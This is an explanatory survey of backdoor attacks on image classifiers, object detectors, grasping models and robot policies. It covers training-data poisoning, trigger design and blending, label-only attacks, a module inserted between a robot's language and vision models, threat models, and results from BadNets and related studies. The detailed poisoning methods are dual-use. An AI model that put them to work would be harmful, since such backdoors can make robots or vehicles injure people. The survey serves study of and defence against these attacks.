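# Threat models for backdoor attacks on image classifiers, object detectors and robotic grasping

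## What a backdoor is, and what the three kinds of model output

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, object or phrase, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model performs about as well as one with no backdoor, so its owner has little reason to suspect anything. Researchers have planted backdoors in image classifiers, which name what a picture shows; object detectors, which draw boxes around the things in a picture; and models that control where a robot arm grips or how it moves.

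The standard example, from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), is a road-sign classifier that works normally until somebody sticks a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign, and then it outputs "speed limit". *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) used a pair of reading glasses. The face-recognition system identified different people wearing that pair as one person chosen by the attacker, and a different pair had no such effect. The note and the glasses are physical triggers, meaning real objects in front of the camera. Many other experiments only edit the pixels of a stored image.

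### How one network comes to hold two rules

An attacker usually plants a backdoor through the training data. The attacker takes some training images, adds the trigger to each, replaces the correct label with a target label, and puts them back in the set. The victim then trains the network as usual. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce its errors over the whole set, including the altered images, so the network learns both to perform its ordinary task on ordinary images and to output the target label when the trigger appears.

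Gu and colleagues explain why this is possible by imagining two networks. One classifies the image, the other only checks for the trigger, and a final layer lets the second network's output override the first's. A real attacker can seldom add a second network, because the user normally fixes the architecture, so a single set of weights has to do both jobs. Large networks have enough capacity for this. The survey *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) attributes backdoors to the "excessive learning ability" of deep networks.

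The trigger is easy to learn partly because networks trained by gradient descent lean towards the simplest feature that predicts the label, a tendency known as simplicity bias. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) lists triggers among such features, along with texture and colour. Networks also learn shortcuts like these without an attacker. *Shortcut-enhanced Multimodal Backdoor Attack in Vision-guided Robot Grasping* (Li, Gao and Chong, 2025) gives the example of a network whose training pictures mostly show cows on grassland. It associates large green areas with cows and fails on a cow in the sea. A trigger is a better shortcut than grass because it looks much the same in every poisoned image and always comes with the same label.

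A classifier first turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, and then assigns a class based on where those numbers fall. According to *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026), adding the trigger shifts the features into a region that the network maps to the target label, whatever else the image shows. Other patterns can produce the same shift, so a backdoored model may respond to patterns its attacker never used. This matters to anyone trying to remove the backdoor by searching for its trigger.

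### The training objective

Let $f_\theta$ be the model and $\theta$ its weights. The training set has $N_c$ clean examples, the set $D_c$, and $N_p$ poisoned ones, built from the set $D_p$. Each example pairs an image $x$ with its correct annotation $y$. Write $T(x)$ for the image with the trigger added and $y^*$ for the annotation the attacker wants. The loss $\ell$ measures how far an output lies from an annotation. Training then looks for the weights that minimise

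$$\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c}\ell\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big)\;+\;\lambda\,\frac{1}{N_p}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_p}\ell\big(f_\theta(T(x)),\,y^*\big).$$

The left-hand term is the average loss on clean examples, and the right-hand term is the average loss on triggered ones. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the backdoor relative to the ordinary task. The survey by Li and colleagues uses the same structure and adds an optional term that penalises poisoned images a person or a program could spot.

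Even when an attacker can only alter data, the ordinary loss over the mixed dataset splits into these two parts, with $\lambda = N_p/N_c$. If the attacker alters 100 images out of 10,000, the poisoning rate, which is the share of training items altered, is 1%, and $\lambda$ is 100/9,900, or about 0.01. An attacker who controls the training code can choose $\lambda$ directly. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) describes code that generates triggered inputs during training, computes a separate loss for them and adds it to the main one.

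*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) uses a much simplified neuron to explain mathematically why a weight of 0.01 can be enough to create a backdoor. Poisoned data turn part of the neuron into a trigger detector. If $p$ is the poisoned share of the data and $A$ is the trigger's strength, measured by how far it displaces an image's features, the detector's push towards the target label grows in proportion to $pA^4$, while clean accuracy changes only by a term of order $p^2$. Doubling the trigger's strength therefore multiplies the push by sixteen, while doubling the amount of poison only doubles it. In a comparison at one trigger strength, a neuron that could learn such a detector needed roughly a tenth as much poison as a purely linear one to send more than half of the triggered inputs to the target label. Real vision networks are far more complex, so the result is better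 used to explain the mechanism than to predict how many images an attacker needs.

The $y$ in the objective need not be a class. *I2I Backdoor* (2024) uses the same two-part sum for models that output an image, with the distance between two images as the loss. The output $y$ is a list of boxes for a detector, a set of maps for a grasping model, and a recorded motion for a robot policy.

### What a clean test measures

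Buyers of a model usually check it on held-out images. In the set-up of Gu and colleagues, the user keeps a private validation set and accepts the model only if its accuracy reaches a required level. The attacker does not need to see that set. As long as it contains no trigger, the check measures only the left-hand term of the objective, which can be low whatever the value of the right-hand term. The trigger must therefore also be rare. According to the documentation of TrojAI, a project on backdoors (which it calls Trojans), a common trigger would go off on test data or in normal use and reveal the attack.

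Evaluations of a backdoor therefore report two numbers. Clean performance is how well the backdoored model does its ordinary task with no trigger present. For a classifier this is accuracy, and the natural comparison is with the same model trained on unaltered data. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered cases in which the attacker gets the intended result. Chen and colleagues define it for classifiers as the probability that the model gives a triggered input the target label. Under this definition, if a test has ten equally common classes, a tenth of the images already belong to the target class, so a perfectly accurate model with no backdoor would score an ASR of 10% unless the evaluator leaves those images out.

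Attacks also differ in whether the attacker changes the annotations. In dirty-label poisoning the attacker does change them. The stop sign with the note on it is labeled "speed limit", and a person who looks through the data can see that the label is wrong. In clean-label poisoning the attacker leaves every annotation unchanged and adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class. This makes the attack harder, because the network can classify those images from their ordinary content and relies less on the trigger. One remedy, described in the survey by Li and colleagues, is to distort the images slightly first so that their ordinary features are less useful. NIST, the US standards institute, judges clean-label attacks the more realistic threat in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025), but adds that they typically need more poisoned samples.

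### Two attacks that resemble backdoors

Some data poisoning aims to lower a model's overall performance. NIST calls this availability poisoning and notes that routine monitoring of accuracy, precision or recall usually reveals it. A backdoor attacker wants those metrics to stay the same.

Adversarial examples are harder to distinguish from backdoors. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker alters at test time so that an honestly trained model gets it wrong. The attacker doesn't interfere with training but exploits weaknesses in the finished model. According to the survey by Li and colleagues, this generally means querying the model many times to find an alteration that works. A backdoor attacker does the work earlier, by teaching the model a pattern, and afterwards only has to show it. Because the attacker can choose any pattern, the trigger can be an ordinary yellow note, whereas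 a sticker that fools an honestly trained sign classifier needs a specially computed design.

In use, a universal adversarial perturbation looks just like a backdoor trigger, because it is a single pattern that causes errors on many different images, but it also works on models that have no backdoor. The practical way to tell them apart is to apply the same pattern to a model trained on clean data. If that model also fails, the failure is not evidence of a backdoor.

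NIST also writes that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training data and test data. This holds for a patch that somebody must stick on a sign, but it is too strong for what *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* calls semantic backdoors, whose trigger already occurs in some unmodified inputs. If every green car sets off the backdoor, the attacker can wait for one to appear and doesn't need to control the test data.

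### Classifiers and detectors

What an attacker can make a model do depends on what the model returns. For each image, a classifier returns one probability per class, and the software picks the class with the highest probability. An attacker can therefore change only which class is picked. The output doesn't include where objects are or how many there are.

A detector returns many results for one image. Each consists of a rectangular box, a class and a confidence between 0 and 1, and the software keeps only boxes above a confidence threshold, such as 0.5. An attacker can try to make the detector add a box where there is no object, lose the box around a real object, or assign the wrong class to a correctly placed box. To remove a box, the attacker only needs to lower its confidence below the threshold. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) calls this a richer attack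 surface than whole-image classification and warns that defences built for classifiers do not automatically work for detectors.

A predicted box can be nearly right, so scoring a detector also requires measuring how closely the box matches the true one. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box is 100 by 100 pixels and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right. They share 80 × 100 = 8,000 square pixels and together cover 20,000 − 8,000 = 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. With an error of 50 pixels, the shared area is 5,000, the total is 15,000 and the IoU is 0.33. Under the common requirement of an IoU of at least 0.5, the 20-pixel case counts as a correct detection, while the 50-pixel case counts as both a missed object and a false detection.

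Mean average precision (mAP) builds on this. For one class, the evaluator ranks all predicted boxes by confidence, then records, at each step down the list, the precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and the recall (the share of real objects found so far). The area under the resulting curve is the average precision for that class, and the mean over all classes is the mAP. *BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022), an early study of backdoors in detectors, uses mAP with an IoU threshold of 0.5.

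Because mAP averages over classes, it is a poor indicator of an attack on a single class. If a detector has twenty classes, each with an average precision of 80%, and a trigger makes it miss every person, the average precision for "person" drops to zero but the mAP drops only to 76%. Chan and colleagues observe the same insensitivity, so they also report the average precision of the attacked class separately.

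Comparing poisoning rates between detectors and classifiers also requires care. Chan and colleagues count altered images, but an image of a street may contain a dozen objects, each with its own trigger. A 5% poisoning rate in a detector study may therefore involve a very different number of triggers from a 5% rate in a classifier study.

### Grasp maps and robot motions

Many grasping models output a set of scores the size of the input image. *Closing the Loop for Robotic Grasping* (Morrison, Corke and Leitner, 2018) introduced a widely copied design that takes a depth image and produces three maps of the same size. The quality map gives each pixel a value from 0 to 1 for the chance that a grip centred there will succeed. The angle map gives the rotation of the two-fingered gripper, and the width map gives how far to open it. Software finds the pixel with the highest quality, reads the angle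 and width there, and uses the camera's calibration to convert the result into a position for the arm. The design is still common. *Skeleton-Guided Geometry-Aware Auto-Labeling for Robotic Grasping* (Sabzejou, Azimmohseni and colleagues, 2026) builds on it but replaces the width map with a map of the object's geometric skeleton.

Here is a quality map of nine pixels, far smaller than a real one:

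$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}0.10&0.35&0.20\\0.15&0.82&0.40\\0.05&0.30&0.61\end{pmatrix}$$

The highest value is 0.82, in the centre. If the angle map gives 30° there and the width map gives 60 pixels, the gripper goes to the centre, turns by 30° and opens to the physical width that 60 pixels correspond to at that depth. If a trigger lies in the bottom left corner and a backdoor raises the value there from 0.05 to 0.93, the arm goes to that corner instead, because its value is now the highest. The score for the real object is still 0.82.

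These maps score places to grip and contain no classes such as "cup" or "hand", so an attacker cannot tie the backdoor to a category as in a classifier. Li and colleagues explain in their grasping study that the trigger's region must instead outscore every other object in view, however cluttered the scene. Morrison and colleagues train their model on quality maps that hold 1 in the central part of each hand-marked grip and 0 everywhere else, so a dirty-label attacker would poison the annotation by moving the 1s onto the trigger.

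The standard for clean performance is looser for grasping than for detection. Li and colleagues count a predicted grip as correct if its rectangle overlaps a marked one with an IoU above 0.25 and its angle is within 30° of the marked angle. An accuracy of 90% under this rule therefore does not imply the same precision as an mAP of 90%, and neither metric measures how often a real arm lifts the object.

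A grasp model chooses where to grip, and other software works out the joint movements that bring the gripper there. A visuomotor policy produces the movement itself. It takes in a camera image, outputs a short motion, receives the next image and continues until the task ends. A vision-language-action (VLA) model does the same but also takes an instruction in words. An attacker can therefore aim to change any part of the action, including its path and the moment when the gripper opens. TrojAI gives a simple example from a video game, in which a boxing agent fights normally until a trigger appears in its input and then lets its opponent hit it. That agent received the game's memory values where a robot would receive pictures, but the attack has the same structure.

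Each motion of the robot changes what the camera sees next, so researchers can't judge whether an attack worked from a single output. They have to define the attack's success over a whole attempt, for example as the arm releasing the cup above the floor. Tests without the trigger are also less likely to reveal a backdoor, because attempts on a real robot are slow and researchers can run fewer of them. If a clean policy succeeds in 45 of 50 attempts and a backdoored one in 42, the difference could easily be chance, whereas the same six-point drop over 10,000 test images would be obvious.

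## What published threat models assume about the attacker

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. Backdoor papers usually give one in a paragraph or two before describing the method. An attack that works in 99% of tests should worry a robot's owner only if somebody could plausibly get the access it needs.

Threat models for classifiers usually assume a data-only attacker, who can alter training data but not the training process or the model. In a typical version, from *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2023), the attacker takes a clean dataset, adds the trigger to some images, changes their labels and uploads the result. The victim downloads it and trains a model using a method the attacker knows nothing about. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes a weaker attacker, who can only falsify some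 labels.

For detectors, Chan and colleagues also assume an attacker who controls only the data, while Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, give the attacker control of the training procedure. For grasping, Li and colleagues limit the attacker to poisoning data. In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), the attacker poisons the recorded demonstrations from which an arm learns its task. In *Robot Collapse* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), the attacker adds a malicious module to the robot's software without changing any of its training data.

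| Paper | Output attacked | Harm sought | Access needed | Who places the trigger | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Class of an image | A wrong class of the attacker's choice | Part of a dataset's images and labels | Attacker, by editing the test image | Share of triggered images given the target label |
| *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* | Class of an image | The same | Labels only | Attacker, by a slight edit, or nobody if the image already has the feature | Share given the target label, counted separately for edited and natural images |
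| Chan and colleagues | List of boxes | Needless braking, a missed pedestrian, an intruder taken for an authorised person | Part of a dataset's images and boxes | Attacker; the tests edit it into every image | Average precision on triggered images |
| Dunnett and colleagues | List of boxes | Objects missed or given the wrong class | The training process, including the loss | Attacker, anywhere on the object | Share of triggered objects missed or misclassified; for misclassification, also the share still reported under their real class |
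| Li and colleagues | Grasp quality map | Arm grips a hand, or hands a person the dangerous part of an object | Part of a dataset's colour images, depth images and grasp labels | Whoever attaches it to the object or hand | Predicted grip falls on the trigger; in robot trials, the arm also grips it |
| Zhang and colleagues | Robot motion | A part dropped or put in the wrong place | Some recorded demonstrations | Whoever leaves the object in the workspace | Number of runs out of ten that end in the planned failure |
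| Wang and colleagues | Sequence of robot actions | Robot carries out the attacker's task | A place in the robot's software for one extra module | Attacker, with an object in the scene | Robot performs the attacker's sequence |

Several of these papers trace their assumptions to *BadNets* but take different ones from it, so knowing that a paper "follows BadNets" isn't enough to tell which attacker it assumes. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* describes the BadNets attacker as someone to whom the victim has outsourced training and who can manipulate it freely. He and colleagues cite BadNets for an attacker with no access to training. So do Chan and colleagues, even though they open with the danger of outsourced training.

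Most of these threat models are vaguest about who places the trigger. Someone must either alter the image between the camera and the model or bring a trigger object into the camera's view. Wang and colleagues list bringing the object into view as an ability the attacker must have. One of the attacks by Li and colleagues requires the trigger to be on a person's hand, so the attacker needs either an accomplice or a victim who doesn't know what the trigger does. One of their triggers is the dial of a reflective smartwatch, which a worker might well wear by chance, and Zhang and colleagues use objects that are common in industrial workspaces. Everyday triggers may save the attacker a visit to the site, but they are more likely than rare ones to appear during testing and expose the backdoor.

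### One printed square in front of three systems

Suppose an attacker prints a black-and-white square five centimetres wide, and three different models have learned it as their trigger.

The first model is a parcel classifier. A camera above a conveyor belt photographs each parcel once, the classifier labels it "standard", "fragile" or "dangerous goods", and a gate sends it down the matching chute. The attacker posts a parcel of dangerous goods with the trigger square on it, and the classifier labels it "standard". The attacker can easily place the trigger because they own the parcel. The distance and lighting hardly vary, and the outcome depends on a single picture. The attacker can only make the model return a wrong class.

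The second is a person detector on a driverless warehouse truck. If the poisoned annotations added a "person" box around the square, the attacker can lay the square on the floor to make the truck stop when nobody is there. If they removed the boxes of people who wore the square, the detector misses a person with the square on their jacket, and the truck may not brake. This requires the attacker to get the trigger onto the victim's clothes, whereas an intruder who wants to walk past a security camera can wear it themselves. The square also grows in the picture as the truck approaches, and the detector processes many pictures along the way. Finding the person in just one of them may be enough to stop the truck.

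The third is a grasping arm. The square can lie anywhere in the camera's view, and the arm reaches for it if the square has the highest score on the quality map. If the square is on a person's hand, the arm tries to grip the hand. Li and colleagues use a fixed camera that points down at the table, so the square's apparent size changes much less than it does in front of the truck. Whether the grip injures anyone depends on the arm's speed and force limits as well as on the model.

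The missed person and the gripped hand are the cases that could directly injure somebody, and both require the attacker to get the square onto another person. Sending the parcel is far easier but does less immediate harm.

### Changing labels, images or demonstrations

Li and colleagues name five routes by which poisoned material could reach a grasping system. A company may pay outsiders to annotate its data, as the makers of the FLIC image dataset did through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. It may use open datasets that volunteers contribute to, or crowdsourced annotation like that used for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It may start from a model that a third party has trained. An insider may also add poisoned data.

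These routes give an attacker very different powers. The attack by Li and colleagues puts a trigger into both the colour image and the depth image, deletes every existing grasp label and adds a new one on the trigger. A volunteer who submits complete recordings can do all of this, but a hired annotator, who receives images and returns annotations, can only change the labels.

An attacker who can change only the training labels has to find a trigger that is already in the images. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* gives cloudy weather as a simple example, but its method uses a less obvious feature. The attacker scores each image by a weighted sum of the pixel values in a small square at the bottom right. With 50,000 images and a poisoning rate of 1%, the attacker gives the target label to the 500 images with the highest scores. At test time, a slight change to those corner pixels raises any other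 image's score above the cutoff for those 500.

This threat model fits a company that collects its own images and pays someone else to label them. It fits less well if the company splits the labeling among several annotators. An annotator who sees a tenth of the images can falsify the labels of high-scoring images only in that tenth, and the correctly labeled high-scoring images in the rest of the dataset weaken the shortcut. If several people label each image and the company takes the majority label, one dishonest annotator has no effect. The trigger is also a precise change to pixels at a fixed position, which is easy to make in an uploaded file but hard to produce with an object in front of a camera.

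Most of the papers in the table let the attacker change images and annotations together, but the attacker usually has to do more than alter data. He and colleagues found that poisoned images chosen at random form a visible cluster in the model's features, which a defender can detect. Their attacker therefore trains a model on the clean dataset to find images near the boundary between two classes, and poisons those. Li and colleagues also train their own model to choose where to put the trigger in each image, and search the whole dataset for pixel values that stand out. Both steps are possible with a public dataset, which anyone can download. An outsider who can slip a few files into a company's private recordings but can't read the rest would have to skip both steps or use similar public data.

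*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence on how many organisations are exposed. It reports a survey of 271 people who work with AI in industry, conducted between April and July 2023. Of these, 71.6% said that their training data was closed to outsiders, and 6.6% said that third parties had access to it. Only 4.7% gave third parties access to both the training data and the inputs of the finished model, both of which a backdoor attacker normally needs.

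Those figures leave out data that an attacker poisons before the company collects it. Among participants whose own training set was closed, 47.1% used no public data, but 10% took more than three quarters of their training data from public sources. Of the 32 published backdoor attacks that Grosse and colleagues compared with the survey, 20 altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, and the other 12 altered less than 10%. Companies tended to take either very little or a great deal of their data from public sources, so the range that researchers study most was the least common in practice. In the survey, 40.6% of participants used enough public data for an attack that needs 5% of the training data. This figure is closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of risk, because the attacker would have to control the right files and get them past any quality checks, which the survey did not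 measure.

The survey has other limits. It covers AI of every kind, and only about one participant in ten worked for a car maker or supplier. The answers are self-reported and three years old. "Access" to training data may also mean permission to read it but not to change it. Still, the 6.6% figure is low enough to matter, because attack papers readily assume access. For most of these companies, an outside attacker would have to go through a supplier or a public source.

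Public sources seem open to manipulation. NIST writes that an attacker with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets used for training, particularly internet data for large models. But it also calls poisoning attacks "difficult to mount in the real world", because they require control over training. Both can be true because datasets are collected in different ways. A dataset gathered automatically from millions of web pages includes whatever those pages contain. To poison the Cornell grasping dataset, which has 885 images, an attacker would have to alter a copy and persuade people to use it.

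Robot demonstrations are harder to poison convincingly than photographs. People usually record them by guiding the arm by hand or remotely, and each is a series of images paired with motions. Zhang and colleagues insert the trigger and change one segment of the motion, for example by making the gripper open while lifting a part. The new motion must stay within the arm's position, speed and force limits, because an industrial controller may otherwise cut it short or stop the arm. The attacker therefore needs some knowledge of the robot as well as access to the recordings.

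### Supplying the training, the model or a module

An attacker who controls training can change the procedure as well as the data. Dunnett and colleagues assume this kind of attacker because their attack adds a term to the detector's loss. They call the assumption realistic because companies hand training to outside services, run it on rented cloud machines, or start from weights that somebody else trained. They cite a survey by Grosse and colleagues in which 48.1% of participants said they fine-tuned third-party models (trained them further on their own data) and only 24.3% used no third-party models.

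That number supports the third ground much better than the other two. An attacker who runs the victim's training controls the final weights, but one who supplies a pretrained model (a model-supply attacker) finishes work before the victim starts fine-tuning, which may weaken the backdoor. NIST describes backdoors designed to survive when the victim retrains only the last few layers on clean data, and Chan and colleagues consider a user who downloads an infected detector and fine-tunes it. An attack that needs control of the loss is therefore plausible for a model-supply attacker only if tests show that it survives fine-tuning.

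The attacker may also reach the training process through its software. NIST lists control of source code, including third-party libraries, as a separate capability. Of the participants in Grosse and colleagues' study, 88.8% used open-source code to develop their models. A tampered library could change the loss even when the victim's own staff run the training. The attacker must first get that library onto the victim's machines, though, which Grosse and colleagues consider complicated. NIST also describes architectural backdoors, which are built into the network's structure. These require access to the model's design or to the training environment, such as a cloud service.

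In the survey, third-party models are the most common opening for an attacker, at 48.1% compared with 6.6% for training data. Researchers have given them less attention, since only 12 of the 32 attacks involved fine-tuning. But the 48.1% covers every kind of third party, including both large developers with reputations to protect and anonymous accounts on download sites, so the share who use models from a plausible attacker must be smaller.

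Wang and colleagues make the supply-chain assumption most directly. Their target is a robot that uses a language model to plan the task and a vision-language model, which takes images and text, to find the objects. Both models come from trusted providers over the internet, so the attacker can't poison them. The attack, TrojanRobot, inserts a third model between them that changes the text sent to the vision-language model when a trigger object is in view. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the other two models' training data, weights or architecture.

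Wang and colleagues present this attack as more practical than poisoning because it needs no access to training. But it requires an untrusted firm to assemble the robot's software, which gives that firm a lot of access. The firm could also add ordinary malicious code that moves the arm at a chosen moment. NIST leaves attacks on the platforms that run AI systems to conventional cybersecurity, and much of the protection against a malicious integrator would also have to come from there, through checks on suppliers and on what they install. A backdoored model may have one advantage for the attacker, because it looks like a legitimate component and someone reviewing the code might find nothing wrong with it.

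An insider can have any of these kinds of access. Li and colleagues mention an employee who adds poisoned data during training in an industrial setting. NIST classifies attackers by what they can change, so none of its six capabilities is specific to insiders. The 6.6% figure counts third-party access and leaves out employees. An insider avoids the main obstacle in the survey, the closed dataset, and in a robotics laboratory may be the person who records the demonstrations. Insider attacks are a plausible threat, but neither source gives a figure for how often they occur.

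### What attackers have done so far

NIST lists three documented cases of poisoning outside the laboratory. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than a day. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to mislead its spam filter. Somebody also submitted many similar ransomware samples to the malware service VirusTotal to make the service misclassify that ransomware family. All three systems kept learning from what users sent them after release. The attacks on vision models and robots in the table instead target a model trained on a fixed dataset.

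None of the three involved a vision model or a robot, and by NIST's description, none used a trigger. NIST's record therefore contains no confirmed backdoor in a deployed vision or robot system. Li and colleagues cite accidents in Germany in 2015 and South Korea in 2023, in which robots hurt people, as examples of malfunction. They say the robots in such accidents typically used older vision methods. The accidents show that a wrong grasp can injure somebody, but they aren't evidence that anyone has caused a wrong grasp with a backdoor.

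The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. A backdoored model passes ordinary accuracy tests, and an investigator may mistake a single failure caused by the backdoor for an ordinary error.

People do attack deployed vision systems, but by simpler means than backdoors. NIST reports that ID.me, which uses face recognition to check identities, found more than 80,000 attempts in the second half of 2020 to fool it with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. Attackers used cropping, masking and blurring against a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages. None of these attacks required access to training. Grosse and colleagues argue that attackers act only when the benefit exceeds the cost. As long as a mask or a blurred logo works, a backdoor has to offer attackers something extra. For a robot, that could be the choice of when and where it fails.

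### What a poisoning rate means in items

The number of training examples an attacker has to alter depends on the size of the dataset as well as the poisoning rate. COCO, a standard dataset for detectors, has 118,287 training images, so a poisoning rate of 5% means about 5,900 images. Li and colleagues train on 90% of Cornell's 885 images, or about 796, so poisoning a quarter of them would mean altering about 199. Zhang and colleagues report a poisoning ratio of 0.1, or 5 of 50 demonstrations.

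| Training set | Items in total | Poisoning rate | Poisoned items |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (detection) | 118,287 images | 5% | about 5,900 |
| Cornell (grasping) | about 796 images | 25% | about 199 |
| Robot demonstrations | 50 demonstrations | 10% | 5 |

The effort needed to poison a dataset depends on how the attacker contributes to it. An attacker who publishes an altered copy of COCO can run a script that adds the trigger to 5,900 images and rewrites their boxes. A volunteer who has to submit each image separately would have much more work to do. One person could supply the five demonstrations used in the grasping attack. If five operators record ten demonstrations each, each operator controls 20% of the data, twice the share that the attack used.

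A small dataset can also protect its owner, because the same percentage gives an attacker fewer samples. Grosse and colleagues give the example of a company that exposes 1% of its data to an attacker. That would be 1,183 images in COCO, 8 in Cornell, and less than one of 50 demonstrations.

The poisoning rate also depends on how much clean data the victim adds. Five poisoned demonstrations make up 10% of a set of 50, but only 1% if the victim adds 450 clean ones. A data-only attacker usually can't prevent this and may not know it has happened. An attacker who publishes a complete dataset has more control over the rate, as long as the victim uses only that dataset.

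The items also differ in size. A 20-second demonstration recorded at 30 frames per second contains 600 images, so five demonstrations contain 3,000. The trigger may be visible in most of these images, while the altered motion may last only a second or two.

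## Dataset experiments on image classifiers

Most experiments on classifier backdoors now aim to make the classifier assign every image that contains the trigger to the one class that the attacker chose. Li and colleagues call this an all-to-one attack in their survey. The first experiments had different aims. Gu and colleagues made classifiers mistake one chosen digit for another, read every digit as the next one up, classify stop signs as speed-limit signs, or give signs a random wrong class. Chen and colleagues set the all-to-one goal later the same year because it lets different people pass through a face-recognition door as the same authorised employee.

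Targeting a single class became so common that recent papers attribute this goal to BadNets as well. *3S-Attack* (Yin, Arnaboldi and colleagues, 2025) describes the BadNets attacker as relabeling images from all the other classes with a single target class. This goal is also simpler for a network to learn, because the network only has to detect the trigger. To shift every digit up by one, it must also recognize the digit.

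### BadNets and its traffic signs

Gu and colleagues began with MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel pictures of handwritten digits. Their trigger was either one bright pixel or a small pattern of them in the bottom right corner. They put the trigger on copies of training images, gave the copies false labels, and added them to the training set. They then retrained a small network that had reached 99.5% accuracy.

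Gu and colleagues tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09% of triggered images failed to get the false label. With the shift-by-one attack, which labels each triggered digit as the next digit, 0.56% failed. The attack still worked when triggered images made up 10% of the training set. Some of the network's first-layer filters responded only to the trigger, much like the separate trigger-checking network that Gu and colleagues had imagined.

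This MNIST test was very easy for the attacker because the corner containing the trigger is dark in every clean image, so the trigger never overlaps with ordinary content. In some runs, Gu and colleagues also had to change training settings such as the step size, which an attacker who controls only the training data could not do.

The second experiment in BadNets used a Faster R-CNN detector trained on 8,612 photographs of US road scenes, with boxes marking stop, speed-limit and warning signs. The trigger was a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower, pasted onto the signs and scaled to the size of each box.

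| Accuracy (%) | Honest model | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images, average | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| Clean speed-limit signs | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Triggered stop signs labeled "speed limit" | not reported | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

The bomb backdoor lowered accuracy on the speed-limit class by 12 points, although the averages look harmless. A buyer who checked each class separately might well have noticed the drop.

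Although the network draws bounding boxes, Gu and colleagues reported only how often signs received each label. They did not report mAP or how many signs the network missed or falsely detected. The experiment therefore shows that a trigger can change the label a sign receives, as in an attack on a classifier. It gives no evidence on whether a trigger can make the network miss a sign or detect one that isn't there.

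In the version with random wrong classes, the backdoored network's accuracy fell to 1.3% when the yellow square was present. The honest network's accuracy also fell, from 90.0% to 82.0%, so the backdoor caused most but not all of the backdoored network's drop.

The third experiment tested an attacker who supplies a pretrained model. A user downloads the backdoored US network and retrains its last three layers on Swedish signs. The resulting network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on triggered ones, while a network built from a US model without the backdoor scored 70.2% on triggered signs. The backdoor therefore survived retraining in a weak form. It lowered accuracy on triggered signs by about nine points, but the attacker could no longer choose which wrong class the network predicted. Multiplying the weights that feed the trigger-sensitive neurons by 20, which requires the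 ability to edit the finished weights, lowered accuracy to 45.1% on triggered signs and 68.3% on clean ones.

### How few poisoned images were enough

Chen and colleagues assume a much weaker attacker, who knows neither the victim's model nor its training data and can only add a few images to it. The victim trains a face-recognition network on about 600,000 pictures of 1,283 people, and accepts an identification only if the network's confidence exceeds 0.85.

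The narrowest attack needed only five poisoned images to make the model identify one particular photograph, with slight random noise added, as a different person. It succeeded in all ten repetitions. With a trigger that works on any face, a pair of glasses pasted into the picture, 57 poisoned images gave an attack success rate (ASR) of around 90%. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 97.5% and 98.0%, compared with 97.83% for a model trained without poisoned images.

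The 57 poisoned images are about 0.01% of the 600,000 in the dataset, a thousandth of the 10% rate in the MNIST test. But the dataset's 1,283 people have about 470 pictures each on average, so the poisoned images make up roughly a tenth of those labeled with the target's name. The training procedure also drew 90 pictures of each person per round, so about ten of those labeled as the target would have shown the glasses. An attacker on a ten-class dataset would need many more images to reach the same share of the target class.

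The choice of trigger also greatly affected the results. When Chen and colleagues made the glasses faint in the training images and solid at test time, 57 images were still enough with medium-sized purple sunglasses as the trigger, but with large black-framed glasses the ASR was 7.25%. The researchers suggest that the sunglasses work better because they cover more of the face around the eyes.

### Hiding the trigger from a human inspector

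A person who looks through the training data may spot a pasted patch. The first answer to this, also from Chen and colleagues, was to blend a pattern $k$ faintly into the whole image $x$:

$$x' = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)x.$$

At $\alpha = 0.2$, a fifth of each pixel's value comes from the pattern. If the pattern is random noise, people hardly see it, but the network can still learn it because the noise is the same in every poisoned image. A data-only attacker who can add images and labels can still carry out the attack.

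An attacker can also blend in the trigger at one strength in training and another at test time. The table gives the ASR for a noise pattern that Chen and colleagues blended into the training images at a strength of 0.2.

| Poisoned images | Clean accuracy | ASR, test strength 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 97.82% | 1.83% | 53.74% | 97.43% |
| 577 | 97.73% | 6.80% | 75.02% | 99.97% |
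| 1,154 | 97.72% | 14.17% | 93.15% | 100% |

The same backdoored model has an ASR of 2% or 97% depending on how strongly the attacker blends in the trigger at test time, so an ASR is hard to interpret without that strength. Blending also changes every pixel, so the attacker must be able to edit the image file at test time. Chen and colleagues concede that this may not be feasible in a real attack, so they also tried glasses as a trigger.

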